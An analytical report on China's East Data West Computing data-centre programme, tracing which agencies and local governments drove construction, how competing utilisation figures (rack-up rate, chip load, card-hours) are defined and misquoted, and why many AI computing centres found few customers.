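# Underused Chinese data centers as evidence of what the state expects from AI

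## What did China build, and who decided to build it?

East Data West Computing (东数西算) is a Chinese government program to place data centers in eight regions, four of them remote, and to send computing work there from the crowded east of the country. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning body, announced the program in 2021 and launched it in February 2022. Over the next three years, state bodies and private investors built hundreds of data centers, many of them outside the program. The State Council, China's cabinet, had already set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030 (Hanso 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*). In July 2025, four people told Reuters that only about 20 to 30 percent of the new computing capacity was in use.

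The Chinese state calls AI a priority, yet it paid for a great deal of computing that nobody used. Local officials and investors may have built too much, as they had with apartments. Someone in Beijing may have wanted spare capacity. Or the people in charge may have doubted that training the most capable AI models would bring returns soon, and felt no urgency about filling the data centers. The explanation depends largely on which part of the state made the decisions in each case, because the agency that drew up the program did not own the buildings, and the cities that subsidized many of them had their own plans.

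### Data centers, AI chips, training and inference

A data center is a building full of servers, computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. The servers sit in racks, metal cabinets with their own supply of power, cooling and network cable. Most servers run on general-purpose processors, but AI work needs chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Chinese officials call a data center with such chips an intelligent computing center. The Beijing municipal government's *名词解释*, a glossary of official terms, lists developing, training and running AI models among such a center's uses.

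An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers by passing enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model. Training the most capable models, known as frontier training, occupies thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months. Some developers hope it will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer someone's question. The chips used for training can be far from users because nobody is waiting for a reply, but during inference a person using a chatbot notices delay.

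Officials measure national computing power in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is 10^18 calculations per second or, by the Beijing glossary's estimate, the output of about 500,000 mainstream server processors. China had 280 EFLOPS in 2024, according to the National Data Administration's annual report on digital development, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025). Most of the buildings that hold this capacity have little to do with frontier AI. At the end of 2023 China had 8.1 million standard racks in use, which consumed 1.6 percent of the nation's electricity. These figures come from *中国绿色算力发展研究报告（2024年）* (2024), a study of energy use in computing by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute and a main source of official computing data.

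### A program older than ChatGPT

Officials designed East Data West Computing before the AI boom. According to Hanso, the idea entered NDRC documents in March 2020, and a pilot began that September in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province. In May 2021 the NDRC announced a national network of computing hubs. *Computing hubs to boost digital strides* (Ouyang and Yang, 2021) reported the network as a measure for the digital economy at large. The implementation plan for the hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, divided eight regions into two groups. Four had dense populations and heavy demand. The other four had renewable energy and a suitable climate, and the plan assigned them work that could wait: back-office processing, offline analysis, storage and backup.

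On February 17, 2022, the NDRC and three other central departments started the program in earnest. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that they had approved the eight hubs and ten clusters, the sites within the hubs where the large data centers would be built.

| Hub | Clusters | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Populous |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Populous |
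| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Populous |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Populous |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Remote |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Remote |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Remote |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Remote |

The program places data centers in the east as well as the west, despite what its slogan suggests. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick for the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that only Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia can reasonably be called remote. Chengdu and Chongqing are western cities, but more than 50 million people live in and around them. China Daily (2022) reported that the aim in richer regions was to move data centers gradually out of the big cities. For Beijing, that means moving them to neighboring Hebei.

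The 2021 plan mentions AI only once, in a list of services that need a quick response, and there it means inference. The plan set a target one-way, end-to-end delay of 20 milliseconds for the clusters. It does not mention training, which would have suited the remote hubs well because no user waits for it. The NDRC was not planning sites for frontier training in 2021.

Sun Wei of the NDRC told Xinhua that most data centers were in the east, where land and energy were running short, while the west had plenty of both, especially renewable energy. Solar power from small installations in the west could cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. Officials also hoped the greener supply would lower emissions. Their other large aim was regional development. The NDRC argued that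 sending data west would draw capital, skilled people and technology there.

The argument for cheap power applies better to ordinary servers than to AI chips. Irene and Nick cite the NDRC's argument that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. But operating costs exclude the building and equipment, and chips are the main expense in an AI data center. Their colleague Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity is only about 5 percent of the total cost of a 400-megawatt AI facility over three years. Halving the electricity bill would save about 2.5 percent of that total, which is a weak reason to put expensive chips far from the engineers who maintain them.

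*释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* (Yang Jie and He Yupu, 2022), a report on the first months of construction, gives another motive. In it, Wang Jiandong, a planning official at the State Information Center, said in June 2022 that lowering the vacancy of data centers in central and western China was one of the program's starting points. Empty racks were thus a known problem in those regions before the building boom. To avoid what it called "blind" investment, the 2021 plan called for entry standards for clusters, including a minimum rack-up rate, the share of a data center's rack space that has equipment installed. It also limited each remote hub to one cluster at the start.

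The usual figure for the program's cost is 400 billion yuan, about 63 billion dollars at the time, but sources differ on whether that is the total or the yearly amount. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* gives it as the NDRC's upper estimate for the whole plan, and Data Center Dynamics' *China plans four more data center mega clusters* traces it to remarks by the NDRC on state television. But China Daily's *Western regions to gain computing power* attributes a figure of 400 billion yuan of investment each year to Xu Bin, deputy director of a center affiliated with the NDRC. Caixin's *China Unveils Vast Plan to Build Regional Data Center Clusters* (2022) also describes hundreds of billions of yuan annually. The yearly figure looks right, because by April 2022 Sun Wei was forecasting more than 3 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China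 New National Data Center Clusters Spur Investment of Over USD298 Billion*.

These numbers were forecasts of the investment the program would attract from all sources, including companies, rather than budgets, and actual investment fell far short of them. Hanso cites Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, as saying that direct investment in the eight hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024, bringing the total to more than 200 billion. Over 28 months, that total is roughly a fifth of the pace Xu had expected.

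### The rush into AI centers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months after the program's launch. Sixth Tone dates the start of the Chinese rush to March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and says it took off in April, when companies began to stockpile AI chips and needed buildings to put them in. At the peak, from late 2023 to early 2024, builders announced over 500 new data center projects. Irene and Nick quote a later count by Science and Technology Daily, a state-run newspaper, of nearly 150 intelligent computing centers in operation by late 2024 and nearly 400 more under construction or in planning. Little more than a quarter of those projects were therefore running. The two totals are similar but not strictly comparable, because Sixth Tone counted data center projects of all sorts and the newspaper counted only AI centers.

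Central ministries set targets for AI capacity only after the rush had begun. In October 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other bodies, not including the NDRC, issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*. It set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS nationwide by 2025, with 35 percent of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, in intelligent computing. The plan also directed new AI centers toward the western hubs and places already strong in AI. Even during the boom, the ministries wanted stronger justification for new projects in areas with a rack-up rate below 50 percent.

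### Inside and outside the program

Strictly speaking, East Data West Computing includes only the data centers in its ten clusters, and a great many Chinese data centers are outside them. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported that in December 2023 the NDRC, the National Data Administration and three other authorities set a goal for the hubs to take more than 60 percent of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025. China could therefore meet the target with nearly 40 percent of its new computing power outside the hubs.

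The 2021 plan provided for moderately sized data centers to meet local needs in regions without a hub. Under the plan, the government could name more hubs later, and some provinces took that as an invitation to seek hub status. According to The Strategist, Shaanxi, which has no hub, built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks for big data in the hope of becoming one, with millions of yuan in subsidies. Xinjiang has no hub either. Hanso describes a 2.3-billion-yuan data center in Shuanghe, 50 kilometers from Kazakhstan, under the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organization that was running 37 data centers in the region by 2025. Its officials present this work as part of East Data West Computing, although the 2022 approval did not include it.

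This loose use of the name has made the statistics unclear. The Strategist credits the program with 633 large and very large data centers, but Hanso gives the same 633 as the total for all of China. The counts of 500 or 550 projects don't separate the clusters from other sites either. The location of the chips gives a rough idea of the split. In CAICT's data for 2025, which Irene and Nick reproduce, Hebei and Guangdong head the list of provinces, and Guizhou and Inner Mongolia come fourth and fifth. Gansu and Ningxia are not in the top ten, but Shanxi and Shandong are, even though neither has a hub.

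Regional capacity figures are no easier to use. Hanso's table of 2024 results for the hubs adds up to 278 EFLOPS, almost the whole national total, even though it has no figure for Shanghai or the rest of the Yangtze River Delta. At least one region, Ningxia, reported its capacity at a lower numerical precision, at which the same chip performs more calculations per second. These announcements show where officials wanted credit for building, but they are a poor guide to how much computing each place had.

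### Who controlled what

The NDRC decided where the program would go by approving its hubs and clusters. It also leads the energy review that new data centers must pass, under the Chinese government's July 2024 action plan for greener data centers (*数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*). Its main inducement was help with energy quotas, which the 2021 plan promised to qualifying projects inside the clusters. The National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023, has since taken over much of the coordination. According to Hanso, central funds and very long-term treasury bonds pay for national data infrastructure.

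MIIT oversees computing as an industry. According to Reuters, an official of CAICT, MIIT's research institute, told a conference that the ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centers by June 2025. MIIT's 2023 targets were mostly for quantity, such as total computing power in EFLOPS and the share of it for AI. A local official who wanted to build could cite those targets even where the NDRC's map offered no support.

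Provincial and city governments supplied the land and did much to encourage construction. Senior provincial officials headed the groups overseeing construction in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and the Yangtze River Delta. Local governments offered builders subsidies, tax breaks and cheaper rent, and from 2023 some gave AI developers vouchers toward the cost of computing. Yang and He found, for example, that Qingyang, the city with Gansu's cluster, was preparing an industrial park of more than 17,000 mu (about 1,100 hectares) and planning to add 150,000 standard racks by the end of 2023. The seven projects under way there in the first half of 2022 had a combined budget of just under 2 billion yuan.

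China Mobile and China Telecom were among the builders in Qingyang. They and China Unicom are the three state telecom companies, which own both data centers and the long-distance cables that make a remote data center useful to people in Shanghai. Hanso cites Chinese analysts who think state-owned businesses are probably the leading stakeholders in the program. These companies carry out government policy, but they also sell services and lose money on empty buildings.

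Private investors are harder to trace. Some were established data center operators, such as 21Vianet in the Zhangjiakou cluster. Others, according to Sixth Tone, were speculators who saw the government's forecasts and built data centers outside the national plan.

AI companies were supposed to rent this capacity. Sixth Tone reports that 144 companies registered with the internet regulator in 2024 to develop large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The largest technology companies had their own sites. Hanso lists Alibaba as an investor in Zhangjiakou, Tencent in Guizhou and Ningxia, and Huawei in Guizhou, Wuhu and Horinger. DeepSeek, the developer of the R1 model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, is also on the list, but only because its finished model runs in the Wuhu cluster. This use, called inference, does not show that DeepSeek trained anything there. The NDRC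 could direct new data centers toward Gansu or Ningxia through energy quotas and reviews, but it had no comparable power over customers, and the 2021 plan did not require AI companies to rent capacity in the west.

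## How much of the capacity was unused, and what do the percentages measure?

Customers did not have to use the new data centers, and many of the centers attracted few. The amount of capacity left unused is hard to establish. Between 2024 and 2026, reporters, analysts and companies variously put the share of Chinese computing capacity in use at under 5 percent, 20 percent, 30 percent and 36.8 percent. Some of these figures cover ordinary processors and others cover AI chips, and they are based on different definitions of use.

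Two data centers could each report 30 percent utilization for different reasons. One might have filled every rack and rented out every chip, but its customers' programs keep the chips busy half the time and run at 60 percent of the advertised speed. The other might have equipment in only 30 percent of its racks, with that equipment running constantly at full speed. The first center has no room for another customer, so only the second, which is mostly empty, suggests that somebody expected more demand than came.

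### Six measures of use

*中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (Guancha, 2026), an analysis by a Shanghai news site, distinguishes five measures that people in the industry call utilization. In *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (Yicai Global, 2026), Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, adds another measure, the share of chips allocated to a customer.

| Measure | What it counts | What a high figure can hide |
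|---|---|---|
| Rack-up rate | Share of rack space with equipment installed | Servers that are off or have no customer |
| Power-on rate | Share of installed equipment that runs continuously | Chips that are on but have nothing to do |
| Allocation rate | Share of chips assigned to a customer | Customers who leave their chips idle |
| Chip load | How heavily the running chips are loaded | Chips that work slowly |
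| Training efficiency | Share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into training a model | Models that nobody wants |
| Paid use | Share of capacity that brings in orders and cash | Long leases on chips that do little |

Training efficiency never comes close to 100 percent, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another or recovering from faults. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of how AI data centers serve their users, treats 40 to 50 percent as a fairly excellent result. A cluster that trains a model day and night may thus reach less than half of its theoretical speed, so counting the rest as idle capacity would make even the best-run centers look wasteful.

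Guancha recounts a Science and Technology Daily report on a center in a western city designed for roughly a thousand AI chips. Its rack-up rate, the share of rack space filled with servers, was below 50 percent, and those servers were less than 30 percent utilized. Multiplying the two figures shows that less than 15 percent of the planned capacity was in use. A reporter could accurately have called the center half empty, 70 percent idle or 85 percent unused, depending on the measure.

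The calculation assumes that the empty racks would have held the same equipment as the full ones. It also combines empty racks with idle servers, which are different losses. The owner of an empty rack has paid for floor space, power supply and cooling, but usually not for the chips, which are the largest cost. The owner of an idle server has paid for the chips too. Even half empty, the western center cost more than 30 million yuan (about 4 million dollars) a year to operate.

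### Where the famous figures come from

Empty racks in western China's data centers were a known problem before the AI boom. In April 2022, China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2022) put the region's rack-up rate, the share of racks filled with equipment, below 50 percent. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had by then been building large data centers for six or seven years. The newspaper cited this rate as proof of low utilization, so it was already confusing empty racks with idle machines before anyone was counting AI chips.

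The lowest of the famous utilization figures, below 5 percent, is for central processing units, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, and not for AI chips. *Tech war*, Che Pan's October 2024 South China Morning Post article on a glut of AI data centers, cited it as the rate for "privately-held servers". The figure came from a report on public cloud computing by the State Information Center, a research body under the NDRC. In a public cloud, a provider such as Alibaba rents computing to many customers, whereas a private cloud consists of servers that an organization keeps for itself.

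Deloitte (2024), a joint report with Alibaba, gives nearly the same number, with use of about 40 percent for public clouds and no more than 5 percent for private ones. It applies both rates to China and the United States. It also describes some American servers whose use rose from 5 percent to more than 65 percent after the US government consolidated its data centers. The 5 percent is therefore a common result of organizations running their own servers, and Alibaba has an interest in reporting it because it wants to rent servers to those organizations. The figure is not evidence about the AI building boom, although Che's article presents it in that context.

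The figure of "up to 80 percent" unused became well known in March 2025 through a report by Caiwei Chen in MIT Technology Review. Chen took it from two Chinese outlets, the technology publication Jiazi Guangnian and the business news site 36Kr. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) applies the figure only to newly built computing resources, and "up to" makes it an upper limit. It reached English readers without a sample or a definition of use. Chen also spoke to contractors, project managers and an executive at an AI server company. Their accounts support the general picture of empty buildings but can't support a national percentage.

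*Beyond the Benchmarks*, a JPMorgan report quoted by Guancha, later estimated that up to 80 percent of China's data centers may be idle. The earlier wording was "newly built computing resources", whereas "data centers" also includes the buildings behind ordinary websites, banking systems and video services. Guancha rightly objected to lumping them together.

The July 2025 estimate of 20 to 30 percent came from four people who spoke to Reuters anonymously because the subject was sensitive. The article refers only to "utilisation rates", so they may have meant rack-up, rental or chip load, and they may not all have meant the same thing. Their range fits the claim that 80 percent was unused, but that claim had been public for four months, and people in the industry would have known it. The article is good evidence that insiders thought the centers were badly underused, but much weaker evidence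 that the right number was 25 percent rather than, say, 45.

By 2026 the usual figure for capacity in use was about 30 percent. Guancha cites one version from the AI research institute of Inspur, a large server manufacturer, as the average use of computing power across the country's AI centers. Guancha doesn't describe the sample or say how use was defined.

Tencent's version comes with a formula. Zhang Jin, who heads the solutions business at Tencent Cloud, presented it at an industry summit in Shanghai, and *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, reproduces it:

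productive computing = nominal computing × efficiency × load

Efficiency is how fast the chips run compared with their specifications, and Zhang put the average at 0.6. Load is how much of their capacity is in use, and its average was 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.3, or 30 percent. The Huxiu article concludes that for every 100 yuan spent on computing, 70 yuan's worth sits idle.

This is a mistake, because by Zhang's own numbers half of the capacity is idle, not 70 percent. Out of 100 units of nominal capacity, a load of 0.5 leaves 50 idle. The other 50 run at 0.6 of their rated speed, so they deliver 30 units and lose 20. Those 20 units are lost for technical reasons, such as network faults and badly organized memory. More customers would not recover them, and a builder who forecast demand perfectly would have lost them too.

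Multiplying two averages can also understate the result. Suppose half of the capacity is in centers with an efficiency of 0.8 and a load of 0.8, and the other half is in centers with 0.4 and 0.2. The averages are Zhang's 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 30 percent, but the centers together deliver 36 percent of their nominal capacity. The formula gives the true average only if the more efficient centers are no fuller than the less efficient ones, which seems unlikely. The two coefficients are also suspiciously round. Tencent, moreover, sells cloud services to companies that might otherwise rent from the centers Zhang was criticizing.

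### CAICT's 36.8 percent

The most precise and best-sourced figure comes from a CAICT count reported in the Huxiu article. About 3.8 billion card-hours of AI computing were available in China in 2025, and customers used 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8 percent. A card-hour is one AI chip available or working for one hour.

Commentators soon treated this figure as a national one. In *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, an opinion piece for the business news outlet Yicai, Guo Jin (2026) called it the actual utilization of the nation's AI computing. In *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破*, Economic Daily (2026) did the same two weeks later and added that more than 60 percent of AI computing was idle.

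The 36.8 percent is based on too few card-hours to cover all of China's AI chips. A year has 8,760 hours, so 3.8 billion card-hours equal about 434,000 chips available all year, and the used part equals about 160,000. CAICT's 2025 study cites a count by the market research firm IDC of more than 2.7 million AI accelerator cards in the Chinese market in 2024. The 434,000 chips would be about a sixth of that year's supply, not counting chips that companies bought earlier or in 2025.

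Some of the cards IDC counted are small ones that would never go into a large cluster, so a second comparison, based on computing capacity, is useful. CAICT put China's AI computing capacity at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, the middle of the year in question. China Mobile's data center in Harbin has 18,000 Chinese-made AI chips, according to Che, and a capacity of 6.93 EFLOPS, according to CAICT, or about 385 trillion calculations per second per chip. At that rate, the national total would require roughly 2 million chips. The 434,000 chips in the utilization figure are about a fifth of that number.

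Huxiu and *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) both report the card-hours, but neither identifies the centers that CAICT counted. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a study of computing sold as a service, describes the card-hour as a standard unit for trading computing power between owners and users. The sample may therefore include only capacity offered for rent, not the clusters that the largest technology companies keep for their own models. This is a guess, but it would explain why the total is so small.

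The sample covers only a fifth of the chips, so the national average depends mostly on the other four-fifths. If those were 30 percent used, the national average would be about 31 percent, and if they were 90 percent used, it would be about 79 percent. The 36.8 percent figure may well describe China's rental market fairly, but there is little support for treating it as a national rate.

The figures from Tencent, Inspur and CAICT agree less than Huxiu suggests when it presents them as independent sources that confirm one another. CAICT's 36.8 percent is based on card-hours, which measure time regardless of how fast the chip is. If CAICT counted hours of actual work, its figure should be compared with Zhang's load of 50 percent, not his final 30 percent. The CAICT and Zhang figures aren't comparable if CAICT counted hours sold.

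### Full centers and empty ones

An average hides how much utilization differs among these centers. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors in 2026 that almost no cards in Alibaba Cloud's servers were idle, according to 赛格大道. Paratera (并行科技), a company that rents out computing power, claimed a utilization of 90 to 95 percent for 2025. Both companies had an interest in appearing busy, though Paratera's profits did rise more than eightfold in 2025.

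At the other extreme, 赛格大道 describes a computing park in western China that used less than half of its capacity over the year. The park had built a hall for 100,000 Chinese-made chips, where the rack-up rate was below 20 percent. The article does not name the park, so readers cannot check the account.

Guo groups the centers by size but doesn't attribute the numbers to a particular survey. Clusters of 10,000 chips or more generally have a rack-up rate above 70 percent, but their servers are only 25 to 40 percent utilized. Among centers with around a thousand chips, the leading projects reach 60 to 85 percent, while most of the state-owned and western ones reach 25 to 45 percent. Centers with fewer than 500 chips mostly lose money. Guo gives a figure of 10 to 15 percent for companies' own general-purpose data centers, which have few AI chips.

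Guo also writes that centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips are running at nearly full load and have sold their new capacity in advance. This is hard to reconcile with utilization of 25 to 40 percent at the largest clusters, many of which use those chips. Most likely, "full" means sold out and the lower range is some measure of chip load, so a large center can have a waiting list even when its utilization rate is low.

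Location and ownership do not by themselves explain which centers went unused either. CAICT's 2025 study describes a center in Lichuan, a small city in the mountains of Hubei province, that was more than 80 percent full three months after opening. At a city-level center in Ningbo, on the east coast, more than 80 percent of the computing power had been in use since January 2023. CAICT chose these as success stories, so they do not represent local centers in general, but they show that not every small or local center stood empty. Whether a center found customers depended on its chips, software and location, among other things.

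### Three targets of 60 percent

Chinese plans contain at least three 60 percent targets for data centers, and only one uses the word "utilization." MIIT's 2021 three-year plan for new data centers (*新型数据中心发展三年行动计划*) aimed for average utilization above 60 percent by the end of 2023. The December 2023 target for the end of 2025 covered the hubs' share of new computing power, so China could have met it even if none of the new capacity was used. The July 2024 action plan for greener data centers set a minimum overall rack-up rate of 60 percent, also by the end of 2025.

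Sixth Tone wrote that the NDRC wanted at least 60 percent of the country's data centers "online" by the end of 2025. This is most likely the rack-up target, since the number, deadline and agency match. But that target did not require a particular share of data centers to open, or the equipment in them to have customers.

A data center operator can have a rack-up rate of 60 percent and still lose money. Sinnet (光环新网), a listed operator, had an overall rate of about 60 percent in 2025, according to the Huxiu article. That year it added 26,000 racks, more than in any previous year, and lost about 759 million yuan. The same rate across all operators in China would have met the government's target.

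### A percentage of how much?

In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) call the belief that China's data centers are empty a lazy assumption. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm specializing in chips and data centers, and point out that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count covers more than 1,000 facilities with a combined power capacity of over 24 gigawatts, and excludes about 50 gigawatts more that companies have scheduled or announced.

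SemiAnalysis sells this count and the article advertises it, so the firm gains if readers distrust every other number. Its objection is still a good one for national figures, because converting a national percentage into idle chips or wasted yuan requires multiplying it by a total that nobody agrees on. The objection doesn't apply to the rack-up rate of a single center, which does not depend on how many data centers China has. Everlyn and colleagues concede that vacancy is high and explain that the industry's history produced both overbuilding and a shortage of AI capacity.

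The official total for AI computing capacity also grew quickly, from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, according to CAICT, to 2,185 EFLOPS a year later, according to official data that Guo cites. If the two counts use the same definition, nearly three times as much capacity was in use at 30 percent utilization in mid-2026 as at the same rate in mid-2025. A steady percentage would therefore mean that demand had almost tripled. Journalists who quoted a figure from early 2025 in late 2026 were describing a much smaller industry.

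### Comparison with the United States

Guo contrasts China's 36.8 percent with a vacancy rate of about 1 percent in North American data centers, where customers had leased 95 percent of the capacity under construction before it opened. But the North American rate measures space without a tenant, while the Chinese figure measures chip time without a user. A tenant can lease a building and leave half the chips in it idle.

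AI chips in American companies' clouds can look far less used than those in Chinese data centers. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* covers a study by the software company Cast AI, which measured tens of thousands of computing clusters on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. On average, customers used 5 percent of the AI chip capacity they paid for. Average use of general-purpose processors was 8 percent, down from 10 percent the year before.

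Cast AI sells software that reduces this kind of waste. Its sample consists of companies that rent cloud servers for their own applications, so it is a poor guide to the clusters where OpenAI or Anthropic train models. Still, Cast AI measured many clusters directly, and most of the Chinese figures rest on weaker evidence. American computing capacity was 99 percent taken by one measure and 95 percent idle by another.

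Occupied space and chip load have to be compared separately. China was clearly behind on occupied space. About 40 percent of Sinnet's racks and more than half of those in the western centers were empty, while American landlords had almost no space left to lease. Leased space and equipped racks are slightly different measures, but the gap is too large to be explained by that difference. No sound evidence shows that Chinese centers used their chips less than American ones did. The gap in occupied space is the relevant one for judging what builders expected, because it shows how far construction ran ahead of customers.

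### What can be said with confidence

Many of the AI centers that local governments and state-owned companies built were still largely unused in 2026. The best evidence comes from institutions with reasons to play the problem down. CAICT, which belongs to the ministry that set the targets for computing capacity, opens its 2025 study by singling out centers led by local governments and state-owned platforms as underperforming. Banyuetan, a magazine that Xinhua publishes for the Communist Party's propaganda department, treated idle capacity as an established fact in *算力供给：短缺与闲置并存* (2026) and blamed a structural mismatch.

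We can also be fairly confident that more than half of the chip time in CAICT's sample went unused in 2025, and that the sample covered a minority of China's AI chips. The busiest cloud companies had little or no spare capacity. There is no reliable utilization rate for the country as a whole. The 5 percent figure is for ordinary servers, and the 80 percent figure is an upper limit that people repeated without its qualifications. Utilization of around 30 percent is plausible for the weaker AI centers, but it doesn't show that 70 percent of China's AI chips were idle.

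## Why did the centers lack customers, and did they fill when demand rose?

Few AI companies wanted what the underused centers offered. Some centers were far from users, many were small, and many had chips that would not run a customer's software without extra work. Builders had also planned for customers who would train new models, but that market shrank during construction. In 2026 demand for computing rose so fast that cloud companies ran short. That shortage is a test of whether the idle capacity was unfit for the work or had just been built too early, because only capacity built too early should have filled up.

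### Distance and delay

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so every 200 kilometers of cable adds a millisecond each way. The East Data West Computing target of 20 milliseconds would allow 4,000 kilometers of uninterrupted cable, more than the distance from any of the remote hubs to Shanghai. Most of the delay comes from detours in the network and the equipment that directs traffic.

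In July 2025 a project manager at a server company told Reuters that many centers, especially in the remote west, still missed the 20-millisecond latency target. CAICT's 2025 study reported that the hubs were "basically" within 20 milliseconds of one another by early that year. Both accounts could be true, because a fast link between two hubs does not help a center outside them, and the local networks at each end add delay for users.

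The missed target mattered for high-frequency trading and other financial services, the examples Reuters gives. Most AI services can tolerate longer delays. CAICT puts the tolerable delay at about 50 milliseconds for text chat, 100 for spoken conversation with a robot and 200 for generating images or video. Yue Kun, a Huawei vice president quoted in Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025), wanted 5 to 10 milliseconds for inference, but Huawei sells equipment for computing sites near users. If a chatbot reasons for half a minute before answering, users won't notice another 20 milliseconds of signal delay.

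The western centers therefore lost some real-time business because of delay, but delay is a poor explanation for the absence of AI companies. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, told Che that government-backed centers were idle because they were outside the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand. Being too small was often the more serious problem.

### Too small for training, too early for inference

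Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of making a large model, in which it learns from a huge body of data. CAICT says that pre-training a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) requires a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips. Hong Rui, co-founder of a company that runs AI computing centers, told Wallstreetcn that some early centers had only a few dozen to a couple of hundred machines. At eight chips per machine, even 200 machines have only 1,600 chips. According to CAICT, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 54 days. A center with 1,600 of the same chips would need about a year and a half to do the same training, even if nothing broke, and competitors would have released better models by then.

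In principle, several small centers could train a model together. China Unicom trained one across sites 300 kilometers apart and kept more than 95 percent of the efficiency of a single cluster. But that was a trial by one company on its own network. Training would be much harder across centers with different owners, chips and software.

Small centers can still run finished models, which is called inference, or fine-tune them for a particular industry. CAICT considers 0.1 EFLOPS enough for this work with models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer. About 260 chips of the kind in China Mobile's Harbin center would provide that. Building a small center for inference was therefore reasonable, but Hong says the early ones had equipment chosen for pre-training. Their owners had paid for fast links among all the servers, and a customer who needs only a few servers for inference has little reason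 to pay for those links.

The centers also had too few inference customers in 2024. Hong said no AI application was yet ready for wide use in business, because the models were unreliable and sometimes produced made-up answers. Liu Jingqian, who leads the large-model team at China Telecom, described inference work as short-term and "tidal", with sudden peaks after which machines sat idle.

Long construction times made the shortage of customers worse. Liu Miao, a computing executive who started at IBM, told Wallstreetcn that an AI center took 12 to 24 months to build and could be out of date when it opened. The rush took off in April 2023, so its first centers would have opened between April 2024 and April 2025. By June 2024, according to Hong, people in the industry could see that more spending on pre-training might not bring the expected return. Many centers therefore opened just after their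 intended customers had begun to lose interest.

### Incompatible chips and scarce operators

Most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips, and engineers have to adapt it, often one model at a time, to run on Huawei's Ascend or other Chinese chips. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Che that domestic chips worked only with certain models, so a company that wanted to train or use a foreign model needed Nvidia chips, which government-owned centers often lacked. Local projects had tacit orders to favor Chinese hardware.

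Many centers had a mixture of chips. During training, all the chips working on a model must regularly exchange results, so fast ones wait for slow ones. Chips from different makers also use different software to communicate. A center with 500 Nvidia chips and 500 Huawei chips is in practice two clusters, and each may be too small for the customer.

Good engineers can overcome some of this. At China Telecom's cluster in Shaoguan, specialists tuned a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters to run on Huawei chips, and each chip then handled 2.5 to 4.3 times as much inference work as before, according to CAICT. CAICT also reports that the equipment maker ZTE and a power grid company adapted more than 140 models to a cluster of about a thousand Chinese chips. Few local centers could do the same. CAICT criticizes the habit of putting construction ahead of operation.

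Large training runs demand even more skill because hardware often fails. After a fault, the operator has to restart from the last saved copy of the model and loses the work done since. Liu Miao put the failure rate of newly installed AI equipment in China at 10 to 20 percent. His estimates of how often failures stopped training on a thousand-chip cluster range from every three hours to every 20 days, which is too wide to be of much use. Hong argues more convincingly that as clusters grow to 10,000 or 100,000 chips, fewer companies can find the faults and keep the machines running. A city government could buy servers much faster than it could hire people with these skills.

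### The glut before DeepSeek

Sixth Tone attributes the idle centers to DeepSeek's R1 model, which matched a leading OpenAI model with far less computing. Companies then needed fewer data centers, and most stopped training their own models and adapted DeepSeek's instead. Of the 144 companies that registered to develop large language models in 2024, only 10 percent were still investing in large-scale training, according to an Economic Observer count cited by Sixth Tone.

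The dates do not fit this explanation, because these problems were reported before DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. In April 2024, Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, warned that localities were building to suit suppliers' sales plans and might create a glut. He blamed weak demand on the lack of popular applications for large models. Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) reported in September that builders had overestimated demand and lacked the skills to run AI work. Che's article on idle centers appeared in October.

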